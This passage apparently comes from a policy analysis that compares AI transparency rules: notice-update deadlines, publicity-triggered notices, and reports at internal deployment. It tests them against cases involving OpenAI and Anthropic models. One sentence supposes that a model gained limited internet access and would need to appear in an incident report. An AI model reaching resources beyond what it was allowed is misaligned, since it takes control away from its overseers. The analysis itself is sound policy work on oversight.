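A 90-day update would be too slow for such a model. If the developer had to update the notice after 30 days, or sooner after a serious incident, OpenAI's next update would have been due by 8 October. The company's announcement on 6 October would have required a new notice regardless of that deadline. If the mathematical model was the one that gained limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI would have had to report this in the incident field.

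Under a publicity rule, a developer that announces nothing would owe no notice, so the rule would not have covered Anthropic's Model 2, which the public first heard of through one of the company's regular risk reports. A rule requiring a report at internal deployment would have covered Model 2, provided that Anthropic filed the report or someone inside the company could reveal that it had not. OpenAI's olympiad model was publicly known but may never have been deployed internally. A government that adopted only one of these rules could therefore have missed one of the models.
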